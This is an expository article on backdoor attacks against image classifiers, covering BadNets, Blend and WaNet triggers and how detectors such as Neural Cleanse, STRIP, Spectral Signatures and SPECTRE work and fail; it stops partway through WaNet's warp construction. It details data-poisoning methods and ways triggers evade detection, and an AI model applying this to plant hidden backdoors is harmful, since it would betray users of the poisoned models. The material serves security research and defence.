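# Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Image Classifiers: WaNet, BppAttack, Wasserstein Backdoor and Adaptive-Blend, and Why Older Detectors Miss Them

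## Backdoor attacks and what it means to hide one

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with those pictures or with the procedure so that the network also learns a hidden rule. The network then behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when a trigger is present. The trigger is a change to the input, such as a sticker on a road sign.

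The triggers of 2017 were mostly easy to see, and researchers soon built detectors that caught them. Four later attacks were designed to escape those detectors while keeping the model's normal accuracy. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the whole picture very slightly, and *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces the number of colours. Wasserstein Backdoor, from *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li), uses a trained generator to add faint noise. Adaptive-Blend, from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), uses a more visible overlay and hides the backdoor from tests on the network's internal computations.

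### A formal definition

Write f for the classifier, x for a clean picture and y for its correct label. Let T be the function that adds the trigger, and c the function that picks the attacker's label. A backdoored model satisfies

f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = c(y)

for every clean picture x. Apart from the choice of letters, this is the definition behind WaNet, BppAttack and Wasserstein Backdoor alike.

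Experiments use two versions of c. In an all-to-one attack, c is constant, so every triggered picture receives the same label, the target class. In an all-to-all attack, c shifts each label to the next class, so c(y) = (y + 1) mod |C|, where |C| is the number of classes. With the ten digits, a triggered 3 is labelled 4 and a triggered 9 is labelled 0.

No real model satisfies the two equations for every picture, so researchers measure how often each one holds on a public dataset. Four datasets are common in this research. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 50,000 of them for training, each 32 by 32 pixels and in one of ten classes such as airplane and truck. GTSRB is a German collection of traffic signs in 43 classes. CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, which backdoor researchers sort into eight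 classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes: heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile.

### BadNets and Blend

Two attacks from 2017 are the baselines for almost all later work. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a fixed patch. On MNIST, the patch was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the ordinary images. They copied a random share of the training images, gave the copies the patch and the attacker's label, and retrained the network on the originals and copies together. Later researchers usually alter the chosen images in place.

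Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the trigger thinly over the whole picture. Their attack, now known as Blend, mixes a fixed pattern t into the picture x:

x' = (1 − α)x + αt

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the opacity of the overlay. Chen and colleagues used a Hello Kitty cartoon and a square of random noise as patterns. They also noticed that α can differ between training and attack. A small value in training makes the altered pictures harder for a person to spot, and a larger value during the attack makes the backdoor activate more reliably.

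A CIFAR-10 picture of a truck is stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, one for each colour of each pixel. If an attacker blends a cartoon into it with α = 0.2, a point where the truck has the value 100 and the cartoon has 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. If the cartoon has 90 there instead, the new value is 98. The result still looks like a truck, with a faint cartoon over it. The attacker changes its label from "truck" to "airplane", then adds the same overlay to pictures of frogs, ships and cats and labels them "airplane" too. These pictures all share the overlay, which the other pictures labelled "airplane" lack. A network that has to fit all the labels therefore learns to treat the overlay as a sign of an airplane, and will usually classify a picture of a dog with the same overlay as an airplane.

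### Why ordinary testing finds nothing

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered. For example, Qi and colleagues altered 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images for their versions of BadNets and Blend, a rate of 0.3%. Chen and colleagues used a much lower poisoning rate, adding 115 blended faces to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, and still reached a success rate above 80%.

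The table gives results for the two baseline attacks on CIFAR-10. Its more recent rows come from *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study of ten attacks. Both groups used ResNet networks, a standard design for image classifiers.

| Experiment | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy without attack | BadNets: clean accuracy / attack success | Blend: clean accuracy / attack success |
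|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 0.3% | 92.0% | 91.5% / 99.9% | 91.7% / 89.0% |
| Tajalli and colleagues | 0.3% | 94.7% | 94.7% / 100% | 94.8% / 94.8% |
| Tajalli and colleagues | 5% | 94.7% | 94.5% / 100% | 94.3% / 99.8% |

The attacks here lower clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained both attacks at the 5% rate with different random seeds, clean accuracy varied by up to about that much between runs, so someone who saw 94.3% instead of 94.7% would have no reason to suspect anything.

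A backdoored model can pass an ordinary accuracy test because the test pictures do not carry the trigger, so the test checks only whether f(x) = y on clean pictures. In the attack Gu and colleagues describe, the user accepts a model if its accuracy on held-out pictures reaches some threshold, so the attacker only has to keep accuracy above it. Over all 90 pairings of a source digit with a target digit on MNIST, error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than in a network without the backdoor, while at least 99.9% of triggered images received the attacker's chosen wrong label. They then trained a detector of American road signs to classify a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the version without the backdoor, and it misclassified 90.3% of the triggered stop signs. It also misclassified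 a real stop sign near their office after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

Lower accuracy sometimes reveals an attack. On CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, Tajalli and colleagues measured 66.8% accuracy for a WaNet model and 73.3% for a clean one. But a buyer would notice the drop only if they knew a clean model's accuracy, and many people buy or download a model because they cannot train one themselves.

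The attack success rate also has to be interpreted according to the type of attack. In an all-to-all attack, the network must recognise the true class before it can shift the label to the next one, so its ordinary mistakes lower the success rate. Nguyen and Tran reached 99.33% on CelebA with an all-to-one attack but 78.58% with an all-to-all attack, which is near the maximum for the task because the all-to-all model scored only 78.73% on clean faces. In an all-to-one attack, a low rate suggests more clearly that the backdoor barely works. Such a backdoor also leaves little for a detector to find, so Tajalli and colleagues warn against treating small traces as successful hiding when the success rate is low.

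### Who controls the training

Who runs the training determines how much an attacker can do and which detectors the victim can use. A data-only attacker can alter some of the training data but does not run the training. Chen and colleagues considered an insider on a data-collection team who doesn't know the network's design or the rest of the training set. Adaptive-Blend is also a data-only attack, in which the attacker controls a small part of the data and the victim trains a new model on all of it.

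A training-control attacker trains the model and supplies it to a victim, who may have outsourced the training to a cloud service or downloaded a ready-made network. This attacker can alter any amount of training data, add terms to the training loss, or set weights by hand. Nguyen and Tran give the WaNet attacker "total control over the training process", and Wang and colleagues assume the same for BppAttack. The Wasserstein Backdoor attacker also acts during training and has access to the network's structure and weights.

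BadNets can be classed as either a data-only attack or an attack that controls training. Gu and colleagues described a dishonest trainer, and in some runs they changed the training settings. But the method mainly works by altering data, so later studies usually treat it as a data-only attack.

Defenders can act before or during training, once the model is finished, or when it receives pictures to classify. A company that trains its own model on suspect data can act at all three stages. It can search the dataset for poisoned pictures, remove them and train again. The buyer of a finished model has no training set to clean. A seller who planted a backdoor would be unlikely to supply the poisoned pictures, and the buyer would learn nothing about the model from a clean dataset supplied instead. Nguyen and Tran therefore left dataset-cleaning methods out of their main tests, and Wang and colleagues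 say that such methods ignore supply-chain attacks.

The buyer does have the weights and can run the model at will. Trigger inversion, a family of detectors, needs little else. It searches for a change to the input that would push pictures into a given class, and treats a suspiciously easy change as evidence of a backdoor. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) regard it as one of the most practical approaches because it works after training and so suits both settings. It requires the defender to have some clean pictures, as do 15 of the 17 defences they tested. Only one of the 17 requires control of the training.

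Retraining part of a purchased model does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored American sign network on clean Swedish signs, as a buyer might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

Results from one setting may also not hold in the other. A detector that fails against an attacker who controls training may still work against one who can only alter data. When Qi and colleagues tried WaNet with data poisoning alone, they had to raise the poisoning rate to 2%, although 0.3% had been enough for BadNets and Blend. At the higher rate, the backdoor left a clear mark inside the network.

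### Where a backdoor leaves traces

A defender can look for traces of a backdoor in the input, the features or the weights. Tajalli and colleagues describe these as three views of the same backdoor. In their terms, ideal stealth is unobservable because no finite set of tests covers every way of looking. Researchers can instead measure the traces in each place, and an attack that evades one detector may still leave large ones.

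The input is the picture itself. Here the attacker wants a change too small for a person to notice. Many detectors also rely on the trigger being the same in every picture, which gives the attacker a reason to vary it. Wang and colleagues state this second goal precisely. Let R(x) = T(x) − x be the change that the trigger makes to picture x. They want

f(x + R(x)) = c(y) but f(x + R(x')) = y for any other picture x'.

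If a trigger is input-dependent, a change computed for one picture should do nothing when pasted onto another, so defenders have no single pattern to search for. The BadNets patch, by contrast, consists of the same few pixels that work on every picture.

The features of an input, also called its latent representation, are the vector of numbers that the network computes for it, usually taken from the layer just before the output. Qi and colleagues write the classifier as F = l ∘ f, where the feature extractor f turns the picture into a vector and the last layer l turns the vector into a label. The vector has 64 entries in their small CIFAR-10 ResNet and 1,280 in MobileNet-V2, another common network. Two pictures can receive the same label and still have very different features. The classifier may label a truck with a trigger as an airplane even though its vector lies far from those of real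 airplanes, and a defender who compares the vectors class by class will then see two groups instead of one. The attacker therefore tries to give triggered pictures features that lie among those of the target class's clean pictures.

Xu and colleagues point out that every backdoor ends up in the network's weights, whatever its trigger looks like. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found that some of the filters in the first layer of their MNIST networks, which pick out small visual patterns, had become dedicated to the trigger. In their road-sign network, three groups of neurons near the end became active only when the trigger was present. A defender can find and remove such specialised parts, so an attacker who wants to hide a backdoor in the weights has to spread it over many neurons, none of which stands out.

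These goals can conflict. Xu and colleagues report that attacks with invisible triggers can be more conspicuous in the features than BadNets or Blend. They conjecture that a trigger that barely alters the pixels has to rely on more influential features to change the label. WaNet and BppAttack mainly try to hide the backdoor in the input. Wasserstein Backdoor tries to hide it in both the input and the features. Adaptive-Blend tries to hide it in the features, and a careful person may be able to see its trigger. The weights received much less attention. When Xu and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, they found that designers of stealthy attacks had barely tested their attacks against defences that examine the weights.

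## What the older detectors look for

The four stealthy attacks had to get past detectors that researchers published between 2018 and 2021 and tested mostly on BadNets and closely related attacks. A BadNets trigger is small, stays in one place, looks the same in every picture and overrides whatever else the picture shows. Each older detector measures some consequence of these properties, so an attack whose trigger lacks one of them can escape the detectors that depend on it. Researchers still use the older detection methods as a first check. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), an attack on pretrained image encoders, includes Neural Cleanse among its tests, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a method for making models unlearn backdoors, scores training samples by their spectral signatures.

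### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, gave trigger inversion its standard form in 2019. For each class t, the method searches for one change that makes the model answer t on all of the defender's clean pictures. The change consists of a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original pixel:

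x'ᵢⱼ = (1 − mᵢⱼ)xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ

With m equal to 1 on a small square and 0 elsewhere, this is a BadNets patch. With m equal to α everywhere, it is Blend. An optimiser adjusts m and Δ over the clean pictures to minimise

ℓ(t, f(x')) + λ Σ mᵢⱼ

The first term is the model's error when t is treated as the correct class, and the second is the size of the mask. Wang, Yao and colleagues adjusted the weight λ during the search so that the model still classified more than 99% of the changed pictures as t. The result is the smallest trigger the optimiser could find for that class.

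To make a clean model classify every dog, ship and frog as an airplane, a change has to overwrite much of each picture. If an attacker has trained the model to assign any picture with a certain 4 by 4 pixel patch to the target class, the smallest change for that class covers at most 16 pixels, while the other classes still need far more. The defender does not know in advance which class is the target or what size is normal for this model, so the last step compares the sizes across classes.

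Suppose ten classes have trigger sizes of 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 20. The median is 99, and the distances from it are 9, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9, 11 and 79. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 9.64, which is comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number. The smallest trigger has an index of 79 / 9.64, or about 8.2, while the next-highest index, for the trigger of size 110, is only 1.1. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median. Medians work well here because one extreme value barely changes them. The same ten sizes have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 26, so the smallest trigger is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean.

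Wang, Yao and colleagues tested four BadNets models, whose trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the picture, and two face recognisers with a trigger tuned to excite chosen neurons. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. On GTSRB, the reconstructed trigger had a mask size of 14.7, against 16 for the real one, and appeared in the same corner. In the two face recognisers, the search found a different trigger that also worked, in another place and less than a fifth of the real one's size.

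The threshold of 2 comes from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) goes too far in treating a model that scores above 2 as more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If ten clean classes had independent, normally distributed trigger sizes, there would be roughly a one in five chance that at least one was more than two standard deviations below the mean. The clean models in the original tests did better than this, but in two of the backdoored models the test also flagged clean classes, including 23 of the 1,282 in one face recogniser.

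A larger trigger weakens the test. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on GTSRB's 32-by-32 pictures beyond 14 by 14 pixels, the target class no longer stood out. On a 32-by-32 picture, a Blend overlay with α = 0.2 has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, although the optimiser may find a more compact substitute. The comparison also works only if most classes are clean. Detection on GTSRB became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had triggers of their own. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, and the trigger moves only one class of pictures to each. The search is for a change that moves all pictures to one class, which the attacker never trained. Wang, Yao and colleagues could still detect a trigger that worked on a single source class, but only by running the search on pairs of source and target classes.

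According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the optimiser can also settle on a poor solution and miss the patch triggers that Neural Cleanse was meant to find. Sometimes it instead finds a natural weakness in a class that nobody has poisoned. One trigger it reconstructed for the airplane class of CIFAR-10 looked like an airplane. A small reconstructed trigger is therefore evidence of a shortcut into a class, whether or not an attacker put it there.

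### STRIP

A defender can also test each picture as it arrives. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends the incoming picture with randomly chosen clean ones and gives all the blends to the model. An ordinary handwritten 8 becomes hard to read with a 5 or a 3 laid over it, and the model's prediction depends on the overlay. If the 8 carries a BadNets patch, the patch usually remains visible through the overlay and the model keeps predicting the target class.

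For each blend n, the model gives a probability yᵢ to every class i. STRIP computes the entropy of these probabilities and averages it over the N blends:

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ and H = (1/N) Σ Hₙ

The entropy is 0 if the model gives one class all the probability, 1 if it splits the probability equally between two classes, and 3.32 if it spreads it evenly over ten. STRIP flags pictures with a low H. The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each blend separately, although Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes. H would therefore also be close to 0 if the model confidently predicted a different class for every blend. The method works because overlays usually make the model's predictions for clean pictures uncertain.

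The defender can set the threshold without seeing a trigger. In one CIFAR-10 model, the entropy H of clean pictures averaged 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 0.28 wrongly flags about 1% of clean pictures. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 pictures with a small patch trigger and caught all of them. The highest entropy among them was below 0.00000001, while the lowest for a clean picture was 0.029. On MNIST, with a bright square in the corner much like the original BadNets trigger, the detector missed 1.85% of the triggered digits at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is slightly worse than the rate of under 1% they report for STRIP overall.

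Trigger size matters much less for STRIP than for Neural Cleanse. STRIP completely separated clean pictures from pictures with a Hello Kitty overlay at 70% transparency, though the margin was thin, with a lowest clean entropy of 0.0035 and a highest triggered entropy of 0.0024. STRIP requires a trigger that works on any picture and survives being overlaid with another picture. Gao and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 backdoor for only seven source classes. The trigger worked on 98.2% of pictures from those classes, but on only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean pictures still differed, and a defender with examples of both could have used the difference. Gao and colleagues concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such a trigger when the defender has only clean examples.

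### Heatmaps: SentiNet and Februus

Grad-CAM is a general tool for showing which parts of a picture drove a network's decision. A late layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small maps Aᵏ, each recording where some visual feature occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score for class c responds to changes in each map, averages that response into a weight αₖ, and adds the weighted maps together, keeping only positive values:

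heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ)

For a stop sign with a sticker that makes the network answer "speed limit", the heatmap for "speed limit" should peak at the sticker.

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) turned this into a detector called *SentiNet*. They kept the part of the heatmap above 15% of its maximum and subtracted the heatmaps of other likely classes to remove areas that belong to the real object. They then pasted the remaining region onto clean pictures and counted how many the model assigned to the suspicious class. A large region may change the answer just by covering the object, so they also pasted random noise of the same shape and recorded the model's confidence. A region is suspicious if it changes the answer on many pictures while the noise leaves the model's confidence high. SentiNet fits a curve around the values from clean pictures and flags any input that lies too far outside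 it.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a BadNets stop-sign network with a yellow flower as trigger. The trigger worked on 134 of 145 signs, and SentiNet caught 114 of those, or 85%. It also flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. On a backdoored face recogniser it caught more than 99%. They think SentiNet did worse on the road-sign network because that network's heatmaps were coarser, so the region cut out often included parts of the sign.

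Some applications, such as self-driving cars, cannot just reject a suspicious picture. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore cuts the region that most influences the classifier's decision out of every incoming picture, and a generator network fills the hole before classification. The generator learns from unlabelled pictures by competing with two other networks that try to tell its repairs from real image content. With a flower of 8 by 8 pixels as the trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.25%. With a Post-it note as the trigger on German road signs, it fell to zero. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 90.8% to 90.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.8% to 95.1% on the road signs. Cutting without filling could lower accuracy by as much as 10%.

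Both methods assume that the trigger is compact and dominates the decision. If it covers the whole picture, there is no compact region to cut out and paste elsewhere. Chou and colleagues restricted their claims to local triggers for this reason, and showed that noise spread over the whole picture can move the heatmap almost anywhere.

### Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation

Other defences try to remove any backdoor that may be present without first checking for one. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced one such defence, Fine-Pruning, in 2018. It targets the specialised neurons that Gu and colleagues had found in BadNets models. The defender runs clean pictures through the model and records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer. The defender then switches neurons off, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean pictures begins to fall. A short round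 of training on clean pictures restores the lost accuracy and may overwrite what remains of the backdoor. Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor depends on neurons that are inactive on clean pictures.

That assumption holds only in part, even for BadNets. When Wang, Yao and colleagues tried Fine-Pruning on their GTSRB model, its accuracy fell rapidly. They then ranked the neurons near the output by how much more strongly each responded to the reconstructed trigger than to clean pictures. The top 1% were enough to operate the backdoor, but because neural networks contain many redundant routes to the same answer, the researchers had to switch off about 30% to disable it, which lowered accuracy by five percentage points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better. Across the four BadNets models, removing at most 8% of that layer's neurons brought the attack success rate below 1% and lowered accuracy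 by less than one percentage point.

One pass of training on clean pictures alone also left the attack success rate of these four models above 93%. A clean sample contains no triggered pictures, so training on it does not directly correct the model's response to the trigger. When Wang, Yao and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the sample and kept the correct labels, the rate fell below 7%.

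Neural Attention Distillation, which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, tries to get more out of a small clean sample without reconstructing a trigger. The defender first trains a copy of the suspect model on the sample. This copy becomes the teacher, and the original model becomes the student. The student then trains on the same pictures with an additional loss:

classification error + β Σ ‖Aₛ/‖Aₛ‖ − Aₜ/‖Aₜ‖‖

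Here Aₛ and Aₜ are the attention maps of the student and teacher, and the sum runs over several layers. An attention map adds up the squared activations of all the feature maps at each location, so it shows where a layer responds most strongly. The weight β sets how closely the student must match the teacher. The defence relies on the assumptions that the first round of training has already weakened the backdoor in the teacher, and that matching attention on clean pictures will change how the student responds to triggered ones, which are not used during the repair.

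### Why poisoned pictures separate in the features

A defender who has the training data usually looks for poisoned pictures by training a network on the whole dataset, including any poisoned pictures, and then comparing the network's features within each class. The training step is essential. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) found no usable signal when they applied their test to the pixels, because ordinary pictures differ from one another far more than a small trigger changes them. The difference was clear in the trained network's features.

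These detectors rely on latent separability, the assumption that triggered and clean pictures with the same label form separate groups in feature space, while the pictures of an unpoisoned class form only one. Qi and colleagues give two reasons why this separation is so common.

The first is a dominant trigger signal, an idea that goes back to Tran and colleagues. A picture of a truck contains plenty of evidence for "truck", such as the wheels, the cab and the road. To label it "airplane", the network has to give the trigger more weight than that evidence. Only poisoned pictures carry this strong signal, and it moves their features far from those of real airplanes.

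The second explanation is that the network learns a shortcut rule separate from its main task. The rule "if the trigger is present, answer airplane" fits every poisoned picture without using features such as wings or wheels. The two tasks are nearly unrelated, and training does not require the network to represent their inputs similarly, even when both lead to the same label.

Qi and colleagues present these as complementary intuitions, and neither proves that separation must occur. The network's last layer divides feature space into regions and gives everything in a region the same label, so triggered trucks could lie in the middle of the real airplanes and still receive the label "airplane". Separation is nevertheless a common result of training on poisoned data, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it for a range of existing attacks.

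### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) applies the idea most directly. Its method is based on the premise that a network gives real and poisoned members of a class the same label for different reasons. Real members have the features of the target class, while poisoned ones have the features of their original class plus the trigger. The method takes the last hidden layer's activations for all pictures with a given label and reduces them to a few dimensions, because distances become unreliable in very high-dimensional data. The k-means algorithm then divides the pictures into two groups, placing each picture in the group whose average activations are closer to its own.

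This algorithm always returns two groups, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, whether or not the class contains poison. The defender therefore needs another criterion. One is size, since an attacker normally poisons only a small part of a class and a clean class should split more evenly. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups separate. For each picture, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the other group. Its score is

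s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A picture with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. A picture equally far from both groups scores 0, and one that is closer to the other group gets a negative score. The score for the class is the average over its pictures.

A high silhouette score does not prove that a class is poisoned, because a clean class can contain natural subgroups, such as airplanes in the sky and airplanes on a runway. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean pictures scored higher than sets that included triggered ones. A poisoned class can also score low when the trigger is very small. The 2021 overview reports that a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 leaves poisoned and clean features poorly separated.

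Researchers who planted the poison themselves know which pictures carry it, so they can check the two groups against the truth. The adjusted Rand index does this by looking at pairs of pictures. The plain Rand index, R, is the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two pictures together or by keeping them apart. Some agreement arises by chance, so the adjusted version subtracts the value E that random groups of the same sizes would produce on average:

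adjusted Rand index = (R − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose a class has eight clean pictures and two poisoned ones, and a clustering method splits them into two groups of five, each with four clean pictures and one poisoned. This split does not separate the poisoned pictures from the clean ones, but it agrees with the true labels on 20 of the 45 pairs, so the Rand index R is 0.44. Random groups of these sizes would average 0.48, so the adjusted Rand index is about −0.08. A perfect split scores 1 on both indices. A defender cannot compute either index without knowing which pictures are poisoned, but can compute the silhouette score from the features and the groups alone.

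### Spectral Signatures

Tran and colleagues give each picture a score of its own instead of dividing the class into groups. Let h(x) be the feature vector of picture x and h̄ the average over all pictures with the same label. Subtracting the average centres the vectors. The top singular vector v is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

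τ(x) = ((h(x) − h̄) · v)²

If nine clean pictures are at position 0 along v and one poisoned picture is at position 10, the average is 1, so each clean picture scores 1² = 1 and the poisoned one scores 9² = 81. If the defender expects at most ε poisoned pictures in a class, the method removes the 1.5ε pictures with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch on the rest.

The method works if the poisoned pictures themselves determine v. Let Δ be the difference between the average features of the poisoned and clean pictures, and now let ε stand for the poisoned share of the class. The gap between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance in its own direction. With a share of 10%, that is 0.09‖Δ‖², and with 1%, only about 0.01‖Δ‖². Tran and colleagues proved that their method can separate the groups if

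‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where σ² is the most that either group varies in any direction. At a share of 10%, the averages must therefore lie about 7.7σ apart for the guarantee to hold, and at 1%, about 24.5σ. The method may succeed with smaller gaps, but the formula shows why a low poisoning rate makes its task harder.

Even a single-pixel BadNets trigger can produce a large enough gap. Tran and colleagues added 500 airplane pictures, each with one grey pixel and the label "bird", to the 5,000 birds in CIFAR-10. The trigger then worked on 89.8% of test pictures. Their method missed 7 of the 500, and after retraining the trigger worked on 1.5% of test pictures, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without the poison. With 250 poisoned pictures the method missed 57, but retraining still reduced the success rate to 2%.

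A detector's elimination rate is the share of poisoned images it removes, and its sacrifice rate is the share of clean images it removes by mistake. The elimination rate in the first experiment was 98.6%. The sacrifice rate can be substantial, because the published procedure removes 1.5ε images from every class, including classes with no poisoned images, where ε is the number of poisoned images allowed for in each class. With ten classes and ε set to 500, it removes 7,500 images.

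### SPECTRE and SCAn

The direction in which a class varies most may not be the one that separates poisoned pictures from clean ones. Suppose clean airplane pictures have a variance of 400 in one direction, perhaps because their backgrounds differ, and 1 in another. If the attacker poisons 5% of the class and shifts those pictures by 5 in the second direction, the variance there rises to only about 2.2. Spectral Signatures therefore scores the pictures along the first direction and misses the shift.

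*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this by whitening the features, which means rescaling them so that clean pictures vary equally in every direction. In the example, the variance becomes 1 in the first direction and 2.2 in the second, so the poison stands out. However, the defender does not know which pictures are clean, and whitening based on the whole class would also rescale the poisoned direction to a variance of 1. SPECTRE therefore reduces the features to fewer dimensions and estimates the clean average and variation with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small share of poisoned pictures.

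The final score has to cope with poison that shows up in one direction or in several. For a whitened vector h with k entries, SPECTRE computes

τ = hᵀQh / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ − I) / (‖Σ‖ − 1))

where Σ measures how the whitened features of the whole class vary, I is the same matrix for perfectly even variation and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, the score is the squared length of h divided by k, so every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. Like Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE removes the highest-scoring pictures, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones. It does so only in the class that looks most suspicious, which saves many clean pictures elsewhere.

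The table shows their results for a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. The attack success rates are for the retrained model. Their version of Activation Clustering removed a random selection from one of the two groups, and they chose the group that favoured the defender.

| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
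| 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned pictures, the two older methods removed mostly clean pictures and so raised the proportion of poison in the class. Spectral Signatures also failed with 250, although Tran and colleagues had used it to remove most or all of the poison at that level with various triggers and pairs of classes. The outcome evidently depends on the trigger and classes. The robust step also mattered. Hayase and colleagues removed 249 of 250 poisoned pictures with the full method, but 203 when they whitened with the ordinary covariance of the whole class.

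Tang and colleagues introduced SCAn in 2021 to detect backdoors whose triggers work only on certain source classes. It treats each feature vector as the sum of an identity, shared by all pictures of a class, and a variation, which comes from things like lighting and pose. It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution with the help of a small clean dataset. For each label, it then compares a model in which all the pictures share one identity with a model in which they form two groups with different identities but the same distribution of variation. A likelihood ratio measures how much better the second model fits, and SCAn flags a class whose ratio is an outlier among the classes, using the median absolute deviation as Neural Cleanse does. It flags the target class of a BadNets attack because that class mixes real members with pictures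 that the network recognises by their patch.

Tang and colleagues noticed that source-specific triggers reduce the separation that the simpler methods depend on. Qi and colleagues still found a visible gap for that attack when they trained with standard data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts training pictures. They also point out that Tang and colleagues' improved analysis could separate the poisoned pictures perfectly. SCAn and SPECTRE can thus detect much weaker separation than the 2018 methods can, but they still require some separation.

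| Detector | Measured quantity | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Size of the smallest mask that sends every picture to a class, compared across classes | The trigger is small and works on all pictures, and few classes are targets |
| STRIP | Average entropy of predictions after overlaying other pictures | The trigger works on any picture and survives the overlay |
| SentiNet | How often the region marked by Grad-CAM fools the model when pasted onto clean pictures | The trigger is compact and works on other pictures |
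| Februus | Region with the greatest influence on the prediction, which it cuts out and repaints | The trigger is compact and dominates the decision |
| Fine-Pruning | Average activation of each neuron on clean pictures | The backdoor depends on neurons that clean pictures leave idle |
| Neural Attention Distillation | Difference in attention maps between the model and a retrained copy | Retraining weakens the backdoor, and matching attention on clean pictures carries over to triggered ones |
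| Activation Clustering | Size and separation of two groups within each class's features | Poisoned pictures form a group of their own |
| Spectral Signatures | Squared projection of the centred features on the top singular vector | The trigger shifts the features enough to determine the main direction of variation |
| SCAn | How much better two groups fit a class than one | Poisoned pictures have a different average, and all classes vary in the same way |
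| SPECTRE | Outlier score after robust whitening | The trigger shifts the features noticeably relative to clean variation in some direction |

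## WaNet: a slight warping of the image as trigger

BadNets and Blend both add content to a picture. Nguyen and Tran believed that this makes their triggers easy to spot, so their 2021 attack, WaNet, instead shifts the existing content by small, uneven amounts, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched slightly. They argue that people readily notice something that does not belong in a picture but are bad at recognising small geometric changes. Neural networks easily learn to recognise such changes.

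### Building the warp

The warping field M gives every pixel a horizontal and a vertical displacement. The value of the new picture x' at position p comes from a slightly different position in the old picture x:

x'(p) = x(p + M(p))

To make M, the attacker lays a grid of k × k evenly spaced control points over the picture and draws two random numbers between −1 and 1 for each point. If R stands for these random numbers, the whole procedure is

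M = φ(↑(ψ(R) × s))

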